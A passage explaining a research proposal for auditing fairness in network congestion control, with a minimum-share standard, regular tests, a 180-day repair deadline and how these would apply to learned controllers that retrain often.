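- **Two standards.** The company chooses a goal, such as a particular kind of fairness, and a minimum that it treats as a fault to repair. The example of a minimum is that flows using any of the five most popular published controllers should get at least 25% of their fair share.
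- **Regular tests.** It documents which links, regions and competing services it tests, and how often, and keeps the results so that others can see whether they improve.
- **A deadline.** It promises to fix any reproducible violation of the minimum within a set time, such as 180 days.

The example minimum is very low. If two flows share a 100 Mbps link, 25% of a fair share is 12.5 Mbps. By Ware and colleagues' formula, a flow that could fill the link alone would suffer a harm of 0.875, compared with 0.5 from an ordinary Cubic flow. Philip and colleagues offer their figures only as illustrations and leave standards bodies, advocacy groups and regulators to discuss what is reasonable.

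Philip and colleagues don't propose a fixed penalty either. A company that found a problem and repaired it could use its records to show good faith. One that never tested, or ignored a known problem, could face bad publicity, a boycott, a competitor's lawsuit or, if legislators allowed it, a fine. The researchers know of no public dispute between companies over congestion control, so these consequences are hypothetical. A company could also choose easy tests, since the proposal doesn't require an outside auditor.

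Regular audits have an advantage over a single review before publication for learned controllers, because the company can repeat the tests whenever it retrains a policy. They would also produce the measurements of harm that Compira's live trials lacked. But a 180-day deadline suits software that engineers patch by hand. A system that chooses new constants every 20 minutes would use almost 13,000 configurations in that time. Its operator would have to test the limits of the permitted range in advance and return to a known safe configuration as soon as a test failed.
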